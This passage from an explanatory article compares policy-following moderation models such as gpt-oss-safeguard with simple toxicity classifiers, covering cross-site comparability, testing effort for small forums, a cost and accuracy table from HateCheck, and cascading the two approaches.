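Comparing sites is harder still. If one newspaper bans sarcasm about other commenters and a rival does not, the first will report more abuse even if its readers behave no worse. To solve this, both could apply a shared reference policy to a random sample of comments while moderating under their own policies. The results would be comparable only if both sites also used the same model.

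Small forums may struggle to write a policy and test it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which saves work but lets OpenAI supply the definition, much as Jigsaw did through its datasets. Testing takes more effort. If 1% of comments are toxic, volunteers would have to read about 10,000 random comments to find 100 toxic ones, which would take 83 hours at half a minute each. They could read fewer by testing on comments that members have reported, but this would not show how often the model flags ordinary conversation.

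### When a simple classifier is enough

Policy models cost more and take longer than simple classifiers. Paschalides and colleagues measured both on HateCheck's short test sentences. They also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts:

| Model | Time per text | Cost per million texts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, run locally | 0.05 seconds | Not estimated | 0.70 |
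| Jev | 0.34 seconds | $33 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 seconds | $120 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.43 seconds | $1,177 | 0.98 |

At these prices, checking Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day would cost about $590,000 a day with GPT-6 Sol and $16,500 with Jev. A newspaper with 11,000 comments a day would pay about $13 with GPT-6 Sol. Real comments and long policies would cost more, but many small sites could still afford to run the model. The price matters most to large platforms and to researchers who want to score billions of posts.

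A platform can combine the two by using a classifier that needs little compute to choose which texts go to a policy model. OpenAI does this internally because it found that careful reasoning about every text took too much time and compute. The classifier has to catch nearly all the abuse, since the policy model never receives the texts it misses. Improving the policy therefore won't help if the classifier gives low scores to hateful texts that contain no slurs.

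OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A large site with stable rules and years of moderators' decisions may therefore do better to train its own classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard is more useful when the rules change often or the site has few labelled examples.

A simple open classifier may be the best choice for a political scientist tracking one forum over ten years. It gives the same comment the same score every time, and other researchers can repeat the work. The political scientist would still need people to label a sample from each period, because the classifier doesn't adapt to changes in slang.
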